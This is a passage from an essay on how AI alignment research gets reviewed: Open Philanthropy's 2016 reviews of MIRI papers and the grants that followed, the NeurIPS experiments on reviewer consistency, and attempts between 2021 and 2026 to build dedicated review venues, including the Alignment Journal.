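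The outside reviewers were seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Four of the funder's technical advisers also took part: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two advisers read each of the four written papers. Daniel Dewey, who ran the funder's grants on AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda, while Larsen and Lifland spent about three hours on each entry in their overview. The staff and advisers then met for a day to discuss their findings.

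### Separate questions about detail and significance

The funder asked the outside reviewers whether the work was new, sound and clear, and how long someone else would need to derive the results. It limited the question of significance to whether the results improved anyone's understanding of how to reason well with limited time. The advisers judged whether the work would make AI safer, and could also comment on its technical quality. A mathematics journal would usually have ended its review after an unfavourable opinion on importance, but here both groups reported on every written paper.

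Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains five outside reviews and four by advisers.

| Paper | Outside reviewers on soundness | Outside reviewers on significance | Advisers on its promise for AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | No errors reported (one reviewer) | High | One said typical, one said below average |
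| *Inductive Coherence* | No errors reported (two reviewers) | Low | Average to below average |
| *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* | One found gaps in the main proof, one wanted more rigour | Low | Average to below average |

The first paper, by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, is about a program that can replace its own code. The program should check that a new version is safe before installing it. If it does this by proof, it has to trust its own method of proof, but Gödel showed that a consistent logical system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency. Fallenstein and Kumar instead used a hierarchy of systems, in which a version that can survive ten updates approves one that can survive nine, and so on down. Each extra level requires a stronger assumption about the existence of very large infinite sets.

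The outside reviewer called this an "important milestone" and estimated that about 20 people in the world could start such a project immediately. The reviewer also pointed out, as a non-expert might not, that the tower did not yet seem to contain a working program for checking proofs, which a self-updating system would need.

Both advisers said they were not well qualified to judge the paper's technical quality. They doubted that practical AI systems would reason by proving theorems, so they did not expect the problem to matter much. One still thought the paper about as promising as other safety research, because most of that research also depends on speculative assumptions about how people will build AI. The other suggested avoiding the problem by letting a system improve one component at a time. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*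 (2016), Nate Soares replied that MIRI had tried a modular design and found that it did not help. He also said that MIRI hoped to encourage software verification specialists to develop tools for systems that change themselves, and did not want to build AI out of theorem provers.

### A proof with gaps

*Inductive Coherence* gives a way to assign probabilities that respect logical relations, so that the probabilities of mutually exclusive claims never add up to more than 1. The two outside reviewers reported no mistakes but were not much impressed. One observed that the running time grows double-exponentially, and suspected that anyone who stopped the calculation early could not tell how close the current estimate was to the final one. Soares agreed about the speed but replied that existing accounts of ideal reasoning cannot be computed at all, so even an impractically slow method was progress.

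*Asymptotic Convergence* is about predicting the results of long computations when the answers arrive later and later. All three published reviews rated its significance low. One outside reviewer found several gaps in a step that the main theorem depends on, and thought the authors could repair them with considerable effort. The other also wanted more rigour but objected to different passages. The adviser found the technical quality reasonable and reported no error, though the proof seemed more complicated than necessary.

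The outside reviewers also disagreed about earlier research. One believed nobody else had studied unbounded delays, while the other listed nine related works and said two groups already had results covering such delays. They also disagreed about how hard the work was. One thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two, but the other thought an expert would need a couple of weeks, and a month or two to write a correct proof.

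Soares accepted that the proof was "a bit lax". Jessica Taylor, a co-author, wrote clarifications on two of the points, and MIRI added them to the paper. In his reply, Soares did not address a third objection, that the proof applied an inequality for fixed numbers to a random number. Even so, the review led to a correction in a proof, whereas none of the twenty forum reviews compared earlier had found a new mathematical error.

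The same careful reviewer also asked why MIRI had not used a standard method that gives more weight to experts with better records, a suggestion that seems to have been wrong. Soares answered that the paper already contained a case in which this method fails. In that case, one toss of a fair coin settles every answer in a batch, each batch is far longer than the last, and the answers arrive only when the batch ends. The right forecast for a new batch is always 50 percent. But after a very long run of heads, the standard method gives so much weight to the expert who always predicts heads that it puts the chance of heads next time close to 100 percent. The second outside reviewer had doubted the argument in that part of the paper, and Soares did not respond to that doubt.

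The reviewers disagreed about the first paper's significance, but the outside reviewer and the advisers were answering different questions. On *Asymptotic Convergence*, they agreed that the result was unimportant but disagreed about its rigour, novelty and difficulty. These reviews therefore don't support a simple rule that experts agree on detail and disagree about significance.

### What MIRI had predicted

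Before the reviews began, Soares sent the funder his predictions. He correctly expected most outside reviewers to be lukewarm. He also said he would be quite surprised if anyone found serious technical flaws. He gave *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* only a 10 percent chance of a good outside review, but it received the best of the published reviews.

MIRI had warned that reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without much longer conversations, whether or not it had made real progress. If the warning was right, the lukewarm reviews were weak evidence that MIRI had failed. But a group making no progress could give the same warning, and the funder saw no compelling alternative to adding expert reviews to its own conversations with MIRI.

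Yudkowsky gave a more specific reason for caution in an email that Soares published with his comments. He expected any technique usable in a safe AI to have a very simple core, so reviewers who had not struggled with the problem for years would think they could have found it themselves. On this view, asking how long a graduate student would need to derive a result counts against the most useful results. But unimportant results can also be easy to derive, so a low estimate of difficulty does not show whether a result is important.

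Reviewing the papers one at a time also hid part of what MIRI valued. Soares had counted *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence* as one result, because the interesting discovery was that their simplest methods did not fit together. One method respected logical relations, while the other learned from patterns. An adviser noticed this and wrote that reconciling the two might be more exciting than the paper under review. MIRI's attempts to combine them led to logical induction. No outside reviewer saw that work in 2016, because MIRI had asked the funder to keep it confidential. Dewey and Christiano reviewed it after an in-person presentation.

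Open Philanthropy concluded that most of the MIRI work it reviewed was "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". Its advisers compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. They strongly agreed that the agenda was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these problems longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 instead of $1.5 million a year for two years, partly because it was unsure of its own assessment. It also wanted to recognise MIRI's early warnings about AI and the time MIRI's staff had spent on the review.

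### Dewey's estimate and the replies

The following summer, Dewey published his own assessment, *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (2017), which set out the best case he could find for the research. On this view, advanced AI will have enormous effects, and people may be unable to intervene once it is capable enough. Designers who lack a satisfying account of how an AI should reason will make many mistakes, and even minor ones could be catastrophic, so they should develop such an account first.

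Dewey accepted several of these premises. But he gave a mature version of the theory about a 20 percent chance of significantly helping researchers build aligned AI, assuming they did little other alignment research. He halved that estimate when he allowed for other research, mainly because he saw more promise in Christiano's proposal to train AI systems to reason in ways that people approve of. Dewey knew of no case in which a complete set of axioms had helped anyone design a real AI system or fix a problem in one.

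He also counted the reviewers' lack of enthusiasm against the agenda. He doubted that MIRI's unusual style and position outside academia explained it, because he would then have expected careless and dismissive reviews. Most of their summaries seemed accurate to him, and some reviewers had praised the Fallenstein and Kumar paper.

Dewey treated philosophers' lack of interest differently. He was "pretty sure" that MIRI's decision theory was a very significant step forward, and he thought few professional philosophers supported it because of social dynamics and poor communication. His confidence came mostly from talking to a very small number of philosophers who had seriously evaluated the work, and readers can't examine those conversations. Schwarz, who refereed one of the papers on that theory, was much less impressed, and his objections are available to read.

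Soares thanked Dewey for a solid summary and then corrected it. He was worried about early design choices that look minor but make the whole system hard to align, and did not think that every small bug in an advanced AI would cause a catastrophe. His example was the 1970s decision to mark the end of a piece of text in the C programming language with a special character instead of storing its length. Programmers are still dealing with the resulting security flaws. He added that a system with a serious flaw would most likely just fail to work.

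One commenter objected that Christiano's approach might look better only because fewer people had criticised it. The commenter estimated that MIRI's approach had received at least ten times as much online discussion. Christiano agreed with the basic point, but replied that his own proposals were easier to criticise because he was already writing code. He thought MIRI's plans would eventually run into many of the same problems.

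The commenter then noticed that all four advisers, two of whom worked at OpenAI, had a background in machine learning or favoured an approach based on it. When the funder supported OpenAI, by contrast, it did not seem to have consulted advisers inclined to be critical. Another participant could think of nobody outside MIRI who knew its work better than Christiano, who had started with MIRI's approach. The commenter suggested several contributors to MIRI's old forum, including Demski and Kosoy. Three of the people named had since joined MIRI. They could probably have checked the mathematics well, but were also likely to think the research worthwhile.

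### A larger grant after one review

Logical induction treats a mathematical claim as a share that pays a dollar if the claim is true, and uses the share's price as the claim's probability. It sets prices so that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The prices therefore come to reflect logical relations and patterns, such as the apparently even distribution of pi's digits, before anyone has proved them.

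In *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support* (2017), Open Philanthropy reported that the finished paper had received a "very positive review" from an unnamed machine-learning researcher with an outstanding reputation in the field and an interest in AI safety. The funder had previously found nobody with comparable qualifications who was as excited about MIRI's technical research. It now gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year, close to the annual sum it had declined to give in 2016.

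The review was one reason for the grant. The funder had also made more grants in the field by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like an endorsement of MIRI's approach. It said it would not generally give another lab a comparable grant for one good review. Its advisers' views, on balance, still left it sceptical, but it now had a stronger case that the research had "a nontrivial chance" of proving extremely valuable.

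A single expert can reasonably support that conclusion. A funder backing several approaches does not need most experts to agree on each one, and may be right to support an unusual idea that a few strong researchers take seriously. A vote that adds up everyone's scores would hide such support if most voters were indifferent. But a funder that keeps asking will probably find an enthusiast for almost anything, so a positive review means less if readers don't know how many other experts the funder consulted about the paper.

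The wider argument continued after the favourable review. When Open Philanthropy later gave MIRI another $2,652,500 over two years, it saw the basic pros and cons much as before. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path to Artificial Intelligence Safety* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) still described the approach as one of the most controversial in the field.

### Two committees for the same papers

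Conference reviewers also disagree often, even in a much larger field. The organisers of NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, have twice tested how much their decisions depend on who does the reviewing. In 2014 the programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, randomly divided the reviewers into two committees and sent about a tenth of the submissions to both. The committees judged 166 papers independently. Both accepted 22 and both rejected 101, but they disagreed about the other 43, or 26 percent. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

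The organisers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. The committees disagreed on 203 of them, or 23 percent, and each again rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. If they had accepted the same share of papers at random, the committees would have disagreed on 39 percent in 2014 and 35 percent in 2021. In both years, they disagreed only about a third less often than that.

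The rate at which two conference committees agree is a fairer standard for judging forum votes. If LessWrong's voters and a committee each picked the best papers from the same pool and agreed on half of them, that would not show that the voters had done badly, because a second committee would agree with the first about as often. Nobody has run the LessWrong review twice with separate random groups of voters, so we don't know how closely two such votes would agree.

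More consistent votes would not necessarily be more accurate. If many voters choose posts by authors they already know, a second vote may give nearly the same result and repeat the same mistake. Adding voters reduces the effect of chance but not of a preference that most of them share. Referees can share preferences too. Two committees that consider agent foundations irrelevant would both reject a good paper on it, and an experiment comparing their decisions would record this as agreement.

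The NeurIPS figures also combine judgements of detail and significance into one decision. The two outside reviewers of *Asymptotic Convergence* would probably both have rejected it, so a count of matching decisions would treat them as agreeing, even though they found different faults and contradicted each other about earlier work. Cortes and Lawrence later found no correlation between reviewers' scores for the papers accepted in 2014 and the number of citations those papers received.

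Most NeurIPS papers also belong to established lines of machine-learning research, where reviewers can compare them with many similar papers. Reviewers might disagree more about alignment theory, because researchers differ about which problems matter, or less, because most outsiders are sceptical of it. Repeating the experiment on alignment theory would require two sets of qualified reviewers, and Open Philanthropy had trouble finding even one outside reviewer for the paper by Fallenstein and Kumar.

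## Attempts to build a dedicated alignment review, 2021 to 2026

Open Philanthropy commissioned its expert reviews to decide on a grant, and an alignment theorist with a new result could not request one. Between 2021 and 2026, several people tried to make expert review a regular service. They proposed a journal, reviewed posts themselves, asked researchers to write more reviews for the annual review, and finally founded a journal.

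### The 2021 proposal

Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, wrote *The Case for a Journal of AI Alignment* because he thought authors got too little deep feedback and reviewed papers were hard to find. He wanted the editors to be one person from each large lab and perhaps some independent researchers. At least one reviewer of each paper would come from a different part of the field. Authors would have to explain how their research helped align AI, and report separately on any danger in publishing it.

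The journal would name its reviewers and publish their reviews. Shimi thought anonymity was impossible in a small field. By the end of his PhD, he could identify most of the reviewers who understood his papers well enough to question them, because so few people understood the work that well. He admitted that a named reviewer might be too polite about a friend's bad paper. His example of useful feedback was Wentworth's review of Turner's post on power, which came from the annual review.

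One critic argued that a journal mainly certifies quality, so it is useful only if it is prestigious. A new one would start with little prestige and could even harm the field's reputation. Meanwhile, the big AI conferences were becoming friendlier to safety research. They had accepted about ten safety papers in the past year, and the authors of those papers would review later ones. The critic would support a journal once most of these conditions held:

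- The field published three to ten times as many papers a year as causal inference, a small field with its own journal.
- About three professors at top-ten universities who strongly shared the field's concerns wanted to be editors, along with about three other highly cited professors.
- Other top AI journals turned away more than 20 great papers a year, compared with about two at the time.
- There was more than a 20 percent chance that someone else would start a worse journal within three years.

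Another critic feared that a separate journal would isolate safety researchers from the rest of AI and do little for their academic careers. Shimi replied that computer scientists gain prestige mainly from conferences, so authors could publish at a conference first and send the journal a longer version. This reply largely satisfied one commenter with the same worry. But the arrangement would not help papers like the one on logical induction, which conferences were unlikely to accept.

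Shimi also suggested a system within the Alignment Forum that would need fewer resources. An author would spend a token to request a review, an administrator would assign a reviewer, and the reviewer would earn a token. Newcomers could earn their first token by writing a clear explanation of existing research. One commenter who saw little benefit in a journal was willing to try this.

Tokens would have fixed a weakness of the annual review, in which a post gets a review only if someone chooses it. But they would not have created more experts. An author could earn a token by reviewing an accessible essay, then use it to request a review of a theorem that hardly anyone can check.

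### Two posts reviewed in depth

In *Suggestions of posts on the AF to review* (February 2021), adamShimi asked forum users which posts deserved a thorough review. One commenter wanted authors to be able to invite attacks on ideas they were confident in, so that readers would have more trust in any that survived. Shimi had something similar in mind for polished research, with a tag to show that a post had passed peer review.

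Shimi then began reviewing posts with Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret. They explain in *Reviews for the Alignment Forum* that they wanted a better idea of what peer review for alignment would look like. Each review summarised a post, tested its argument in detail and then discussed its relevance to the field.

Shimi wrote the first, *Review of "Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute"* (2021), about a post by Daniel Kokotajlo on when transformative AI might arrive. Kokotajlo imagined that developers had a trillion times more computing power but no new ideas, and described several powerful systems they could build. Ajeya Cotra's earlier report implied about a 50 percent chance that this much computing power would be enough for transformative AI. Kokotajlo thought the chance was higher. He calculated that someone who put it at 80 percent but otherwise agreed with Cotra should expect transformative AI by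 the late 2030s.

The reviewers objected that the argument mattered only if a trillionfold increase in computing power was possible soon, a claim Kokotajlo had not defended. He replied that he did not believe it was, but that if a trillionfold increase would very probably be enough, this made it more likely that a millionfold increase would be too. One reviewer admitted misreading a key phrase, but still saw no reason why scenarios with a trillion times more computing power should change the odds for a million times more.

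Another participant used two coin tosses to show what was wrong with the inference. You score 1 if the first coin lands heads. If it lands tails, you score 2 if the second coin lands heads and 3 if it lands tails. The chances of scoring 1, 2 and 3 are 50, 25 and 25 percent. You then learn that the second coin landed heads, which rules out a score of 3. The second coin gives you no information about the first, so scores of 1 and 2 now have a 50 percent chance each. Scaling up their original chances in proportion would wrongly give 67 and 33 percent. In the same way, ruling out the need for more than a trillionfold increase does not necessarily make a millionfold increase more likely to be enough.

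Kokotajlo agreed that the result depends on how the new evidence bears on each remaining possibility. But he argued that his scenarios would work almost as well with a tenth of the computing power, and only slightly worse again with a hundredth, so the lower amounts should become more likely. The participants identified the step they disagreed about, which is much of what an author can hope for from a referee, but they did not settle the question.

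Three people approved a review that attributed to Kokotajlo a premise he rejected. They also acknowledged that none of them had studied Cotra's report in detail, although the post relied on it. A journal would normally have shown Kokotajlo the review before publication, but the mistaken objection stayed in this one and readers had to find the correction in the comments.

The second review, by Jérémy Perret, covered Demski's research agenda *Learning Normativity*. Demski wanted an AI to learn correct behaviour from people without treating any source of feedback as fully reliable. His main example was language. People learn English even though nobody can state all its rules, and the rules they do state don't quite fit how they speak. An AI learning this way would also have to doubt feedback about how to interpret feedback, and so on without end.

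Perret objected that language has no single standard of correct use. Journalists and novelists treat facts differently, for example, so a system that writes better than people would have to satisfy many separate norms. He also found that the post did not define "feedback" or "process", and that it argued the agenda was useful without showing that safety depended on it. Demski had made that case in a later post.

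Demski could act on all of these points. But Perret did not report checking the most technical section. That section tried to meet the agenda's requirements with quantilizers, which are agents that choose at random from among their better options instead of always taking the best. Perret called the section too technical for the rest of the post and suggested publishing it separately. The review therefore gives little evidence of whether volunteers would check the mathematics in a theory post.

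A reader worried that public reviews would make authors uncomfortable and might discourage them from writing. One reviewer replied that anyone who publishes on an open forum should value a thoughtful review, but agreed that it would be good to notify authors first.

The trial seems to have stopped after two reviews, and it is unclear why. The work may have been too much for three volunteers, who had to agree on each review and received only comments in return.

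### The call for reviews in January 2023

By January 2023, according to the LessWrong team, many people had said that alignment research needed more review. The team hesitated to set up an official process because researchers did not share standards of quality and nobody had time to maintain one. Instead, it asked researchers to review alignment posts from 2021 in the annual review already under way.

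Of the 88 alignment posts nominated for the annual review, the team highlighted the ten that Alignment Forum users had ranked highest in the preliminary vote and said they all deserved serious reviews. This made sense because many people would read those posts, but it directed reviewers to the work that was already most popular.

The team had named Rohin Shah as someone who wanted more review, but he replied that his view was mixed. He thought a lot of alignment work was confused or made claims without arguing for them. But he wrote that reviewers could fix this only if they were "more epistemically competent than the post authors", which he thought unlikely. Buck Shlegeris, another alignment researcher the team had named, agreed.

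Another commenter answered that reviewers can help even if they make as many mistakes as the author, as long as they make different ones. Suppose an author and a reviewer each miss 30 percent of the errors in a draft. Together they miss only 9 percent if their mistakes are independent, but the full 30 percent if they overlook the same errors. Shah accepted that he had overstated his point but still did not expect reviewers to catch problems. He thought that forum commenters engaged poorly with details and that most did not know enough machine learning to judge a technical paper.

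A reviewer from another part of the field is more likely to have different blind spots, which supports Shimi's rule that each paper should have such a reviewer. But that reviewer may lack the background to check the details. The commenter who asked Shah about separating reviews of significance from reviews of detail doubted, for example, that an agent foundations researcher would help much with the details of an interpretability paper.

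A member of the LessWrong team thought it was self-defeating for capable critics to complain about the quality of posts while doubting that review could work, since they could presumably write good reviews themselves. Shah said he had written several technical reviews as comments in the previous six months, but suspected they had little value to anyone except the authors.

The team member also answered Shah's prediction that reviewers would repeat old disagreements about significance, arguing that it would be useful for the field to know if the highest-ranked work was disputed. Shah said everyone already knew, because almost any piece of alignment research is disputed outside the group that produced it. Researchers like him do know this, but a newcomer or donor may not know which agendas other specialists reject, or why.

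Shah did think a review could usefully show which of a work's technical claims were disputed. Annual review votes cannot do this, because each voter gives a post a single score.

The team member suggested that detailed reviews might be more useful soon after publication, and judgements of significance a couple of years later. If so, the annual review comes at the right time to judge significance but too late to check proofs. Turner's false claim about power fits this pattern, since Kosoy and Shah had pointed out his mistake before the annual review began.

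In the same discussion, Farquhar, who had listed the reasons alignment researchers avoid existing journals, proposed a well-funded journal that would pay for careful reviews. It would reject unsuitable papers within about a week and return its first reviews within about two weeks. He worried that alignment researchers were forming cliques whose members felt good about their work and ignored outside criticism.

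Another participant opposed a separate journal because it would divide readers' attention. That participant wanted to pay for reviews on LessWrong and rank research posts by reviewers' ratings and citations instead of ordinary votes. Farquhar had once helped try to rebuild OpenReview, a website that many conferences use for reviewing, but the software had become too complicated for the few engineers available. He thought starting a journal would be easier.

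### A journal for foundational research

Three years later, Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay started the Alignment Journal, which was much like the journal Farquhar had described. They chose foundational research as its first focus because they thought existing conferences served it badly. They had hoped to take the first submissions in April 2026 at the earliest. By early September, the journal had announced no accepted papers. It was inviting selected authors to submit and planned to open submissions to everyone in October.

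Eight senior editors decide which papers to accept and usually appoint another editor to handle each one. They include Vanessa Kosoy, Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT and Benjamin Van Roy of Stanford. Christiano is among the seven advisers, who do not normally handle papers. Having several university professors involved partly meets one of the 2021 critic's conditions.

The journal accepts a paper only if its main claim would still matter without any particular model, dataset or benchmark. The claim can be a theorem, a formal framework or a conceptual argument "precise enough to be wrong". The journal lists agent foundations among its welcome subjects, and the editors want more negative results, including counterexamples, refutations and failed attempts to formalise an idea.

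To be accepted by the journal, a paper must be correct, add to our understanding of intelligent systems, and be the most valuable thing that at least some alignment researchers could read now. In the annual review, a theorem that matters to 15 people can rank below an essay that 50 people like a little. At the journal, an editor can accept the theorem because of those 15, provided the proof is right.

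Some posts that did well on the forums would probably not qualify. The editors reject agenda and position essays without a strong technical or conceptual contribution, so they might reject Ngo's *Realism about Rationality*. They also reject surveys without deep synthesis, which would probably rule out the Shallow Reviews. *Embedded Agents* would have a better chance, because a paper that explains or combines existing ideas can qualify if it offers enough insight.

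Readers of the journal's first announcement questioned its scope and its name. One reader, who thought most of the key problems in alignment were philosophical, asked whether the journal would accept speculative philosophy that was unclear even to its author. A member of the journal team replied that a new technical journal could suffer from "even a slight perception of softness", but that excluding the work that matters would be pointless. The journal's initial scope includes moral philosophy and precise conceptual arguments, and the team has invited proposals for refining it. Under that scope, most early, unclear work will have to stay on the forums, including work by theorists still trying to define their problem.

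Another reader thought "theoretical AI safety" would be a more accurate name, because much of the research in scope is not about giving an AI human values. This reader, for example, was studying which AI systems would be safe even if they lacked such values, because they do not pursue goals without restraint. The team kept the name, but the scope covers agency, incentives and long-term behaviour in general.

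### What a reader learns from the review

Most journals tell readers only that a paper was accepted. The Alignment Journal plans to publish each paper with a second abstract, in which one of the paper's reviewers explains its strengths and weaknesses and who would benefit from reading it. The team tested this on the proceedings of ODYSSEY, a 2025 conference on the mathematics of alignment. The proceedings included Demski's *Communication & Trust*, which is about when an agent has reason to rewrite its own decision procedure.

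Demski's paper concerns updateless decision theory, a relative of functional decision theory. An agent using this theory roughly follows the plan it would have chosen before learning about its situation. Demski defined a fair decision problem as one that rewards or punishes agents only for what they decide. A problem that fined any agent for using a certain theory would be unfair. He then proved that, in certain fair problems, an updateless agent that trusts itself to follow its own advice never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. He also gave conditions under which this trust is justified.

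Demski wrote in his abstract that earlier proofs were not entirely satisfying because they relied on strong assumptions. The reviewer, Daniel Alexander Herrmann, warned that the new theorems also rely on strong assumptions, and that readers looking for surprising mathematics may find the proofs anticlimactic. Herrmann thought the main contribution was to clarify the concepts, especially fairness.

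Herrmann also pointed out that Demski's framework treats two copies of an agent, one seeing red and the other green, the same as a single agent that sees either red or green. Updateless theories also treat these situations alike, but theories in which an agent revises its plans after an observation may not. The framework therefore favours the theory that Demski set out to study and is less suitable for comparing it with its rivals, as he acknowledged.

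Few readers could have noticed this, and Herrmann explained it in a few sentences. The agenda surveys' summaries of agent foundations contain no warning this specific. But the abstract does not show how closely he checked the proofs. Reviewers were instructed to describe weaknesses and avoid an overall verdict, so readers also do not learn whether he thought the paper would help with alignment.

Authors must accept the reviewer's abstract or withdraw the paper, in which case the journal publishes neither. This gives editors a reason to look for wording both sides can accept, which could soften serious criticism. The team had feared conflicts over the abstracts but reported very few at ODYSSEY.

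### Paying reviewers and finding them

ODYSSEY offered $200 for a useful review, another $200 if it was excellent and $100 for the extra abstract. The journal plans to pay more. Under one possible scheme, a reviewer would earn $100 plus $20 a page, and twice that if the review was excellent. The reviewer would also get $100 for each week short of four that the review took, and $300 for the abstract. An excellent review of a 20-page paper, finished in two weeks and including the abstract, would therefore earn $1,500.

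This is good pay for a few days' work, but a forum critic who spent about 100 hours on each assessment of someone else's agenda would earn only $15 an hour. Some government employees and foreign students cannot accept payment, though they could ask the journal to give the money to a nonprofit. The team recognised that editors might overpay their friends, and said it would change or drop the scheme if it had bad effects.

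The team expects to spend about $3,000 per paper on reviewers. At that rate, reviewing a dozen papers, roughly the number of foundational posts on the annual review's final ballot in 2021 or 2023, would cost about $36,000. That is less than the usual cost of producing a single research paper in the United States, which the team estimates at $50,000 to $200,000. The journal could therefore afford to review these posts if it could find enough qualified reviewers, which Open Philanthropy struggled to do in 2016.

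The journal will list papers under review on its website, and any researcher can volunteer to review one. Editors will judge volunteers by their expertise and usually invite no more than one reviewer suggested by the author. A volunteer who wants to read the paper may put in more effort than a reluctant referee, just as forum users comment on posts that interest them. If nobody volunteers, the editor must still find reviewers, so an obscure paper can get an expert's attention without first attracting readers.

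Reviewers remain anonymous while they discuss a paper, and the journal normally publishes their names only if it accepts the paper. The team acknowledged that a reviewer could therefore still get a good paper rejected unfairly without being named. Reviewers can ask the author questions before they write their first report, so that they don't base it on a misunderstanding. This might have prevented the mistake Shimi's group made about Kokotajlo's premise.

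### Using AI to find reviewers and errors

The Alignment Journal's first priority is using language models to find reviewers. A model can suggest people in neighbouring fields whom an editor has never met, and bad suggestions do little harm because the editor can ignore them. This should help with agent foundations, where the right reviewer might be a logician or an economist who has never used LessWrong.

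The team is also building a tool to look for serious errors that an editor can confirm before sending a paper out for review. At first, only the editor will see the results. If the tool proves reliable, the journal may return flagged papers automatically, though authors could resubmit after considering the criticism and fixing any real problems. Reviewers may also get an AI report on the paper, but only after submitting their own reviews, so that it does not influence their first opinion.

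The best evidence the team found for such tools came from AAAI-26, a large AI conference that gave each of 22,977 submissions one clearly labelled AI review. In 5,834 survey responses, participants on average rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine measures. One of the largest differences was in finding technical errors. The AI reviews were weaker at judging novelty and significance. Forum comments contain plenty of opinions on significance but little checking of detail, so AI reviews could supply some of that checking.

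But the survey measured what people thought of the reviews, not how many of the reported errors were real. About 47 percent of reviewers said the AI had caught problems humans would struggle to find, and 49 percent said it had missed problems humans would catch. Only 14 percent said it had changed their evaluation. Most AAAI papers also differ from a post on decision theory, where a valid proof can depend on a doubtful definition.

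### Work that authors do not submit

The journal can review a theory only if its author submits it. With few exceptions, the author must first post it to a recognised preprint site, so forum posts usually don't qualify unless someone turns them into papers. Much of agent foundations exists only as forum posts, and the journal pays reviewers but does not pay authors to rewrite their posts as papers.

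Critics could also get such work checked by submitting a counterexample to a claim made on the forums as a separate paper, because the journal accepts negative results. Thornley's critique of coherence arguments might have qualified. But the critic would have to find the error before any reviewer was paid to look for one.

The journal will not publish a reviewer's abstract for a paper it rejects. If a listed paper never appears, readers may guess that it was rejected or withdrawn, but they will not learn whether a reviewer found an error in a proof or thought the result unimportant. Reviewers may publish their own comments. If they don't, a post based on a false theorem from a rejected paper could stay on LessWrong without a warning.

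The editors also belong to the small field whose work they judge. Kosoy has the expertise to judge a paper on infra-Bayesianism, but she leads that research, and the journal's early plans left its rules on conflicts of interest undecided. To review such a paper independently, the other editors would have to find someone outside Kosoy's group who could follow the mathematics. An adviser who does not handle papers can hear complaints against editors, but this would not remove the need for that reviewer.
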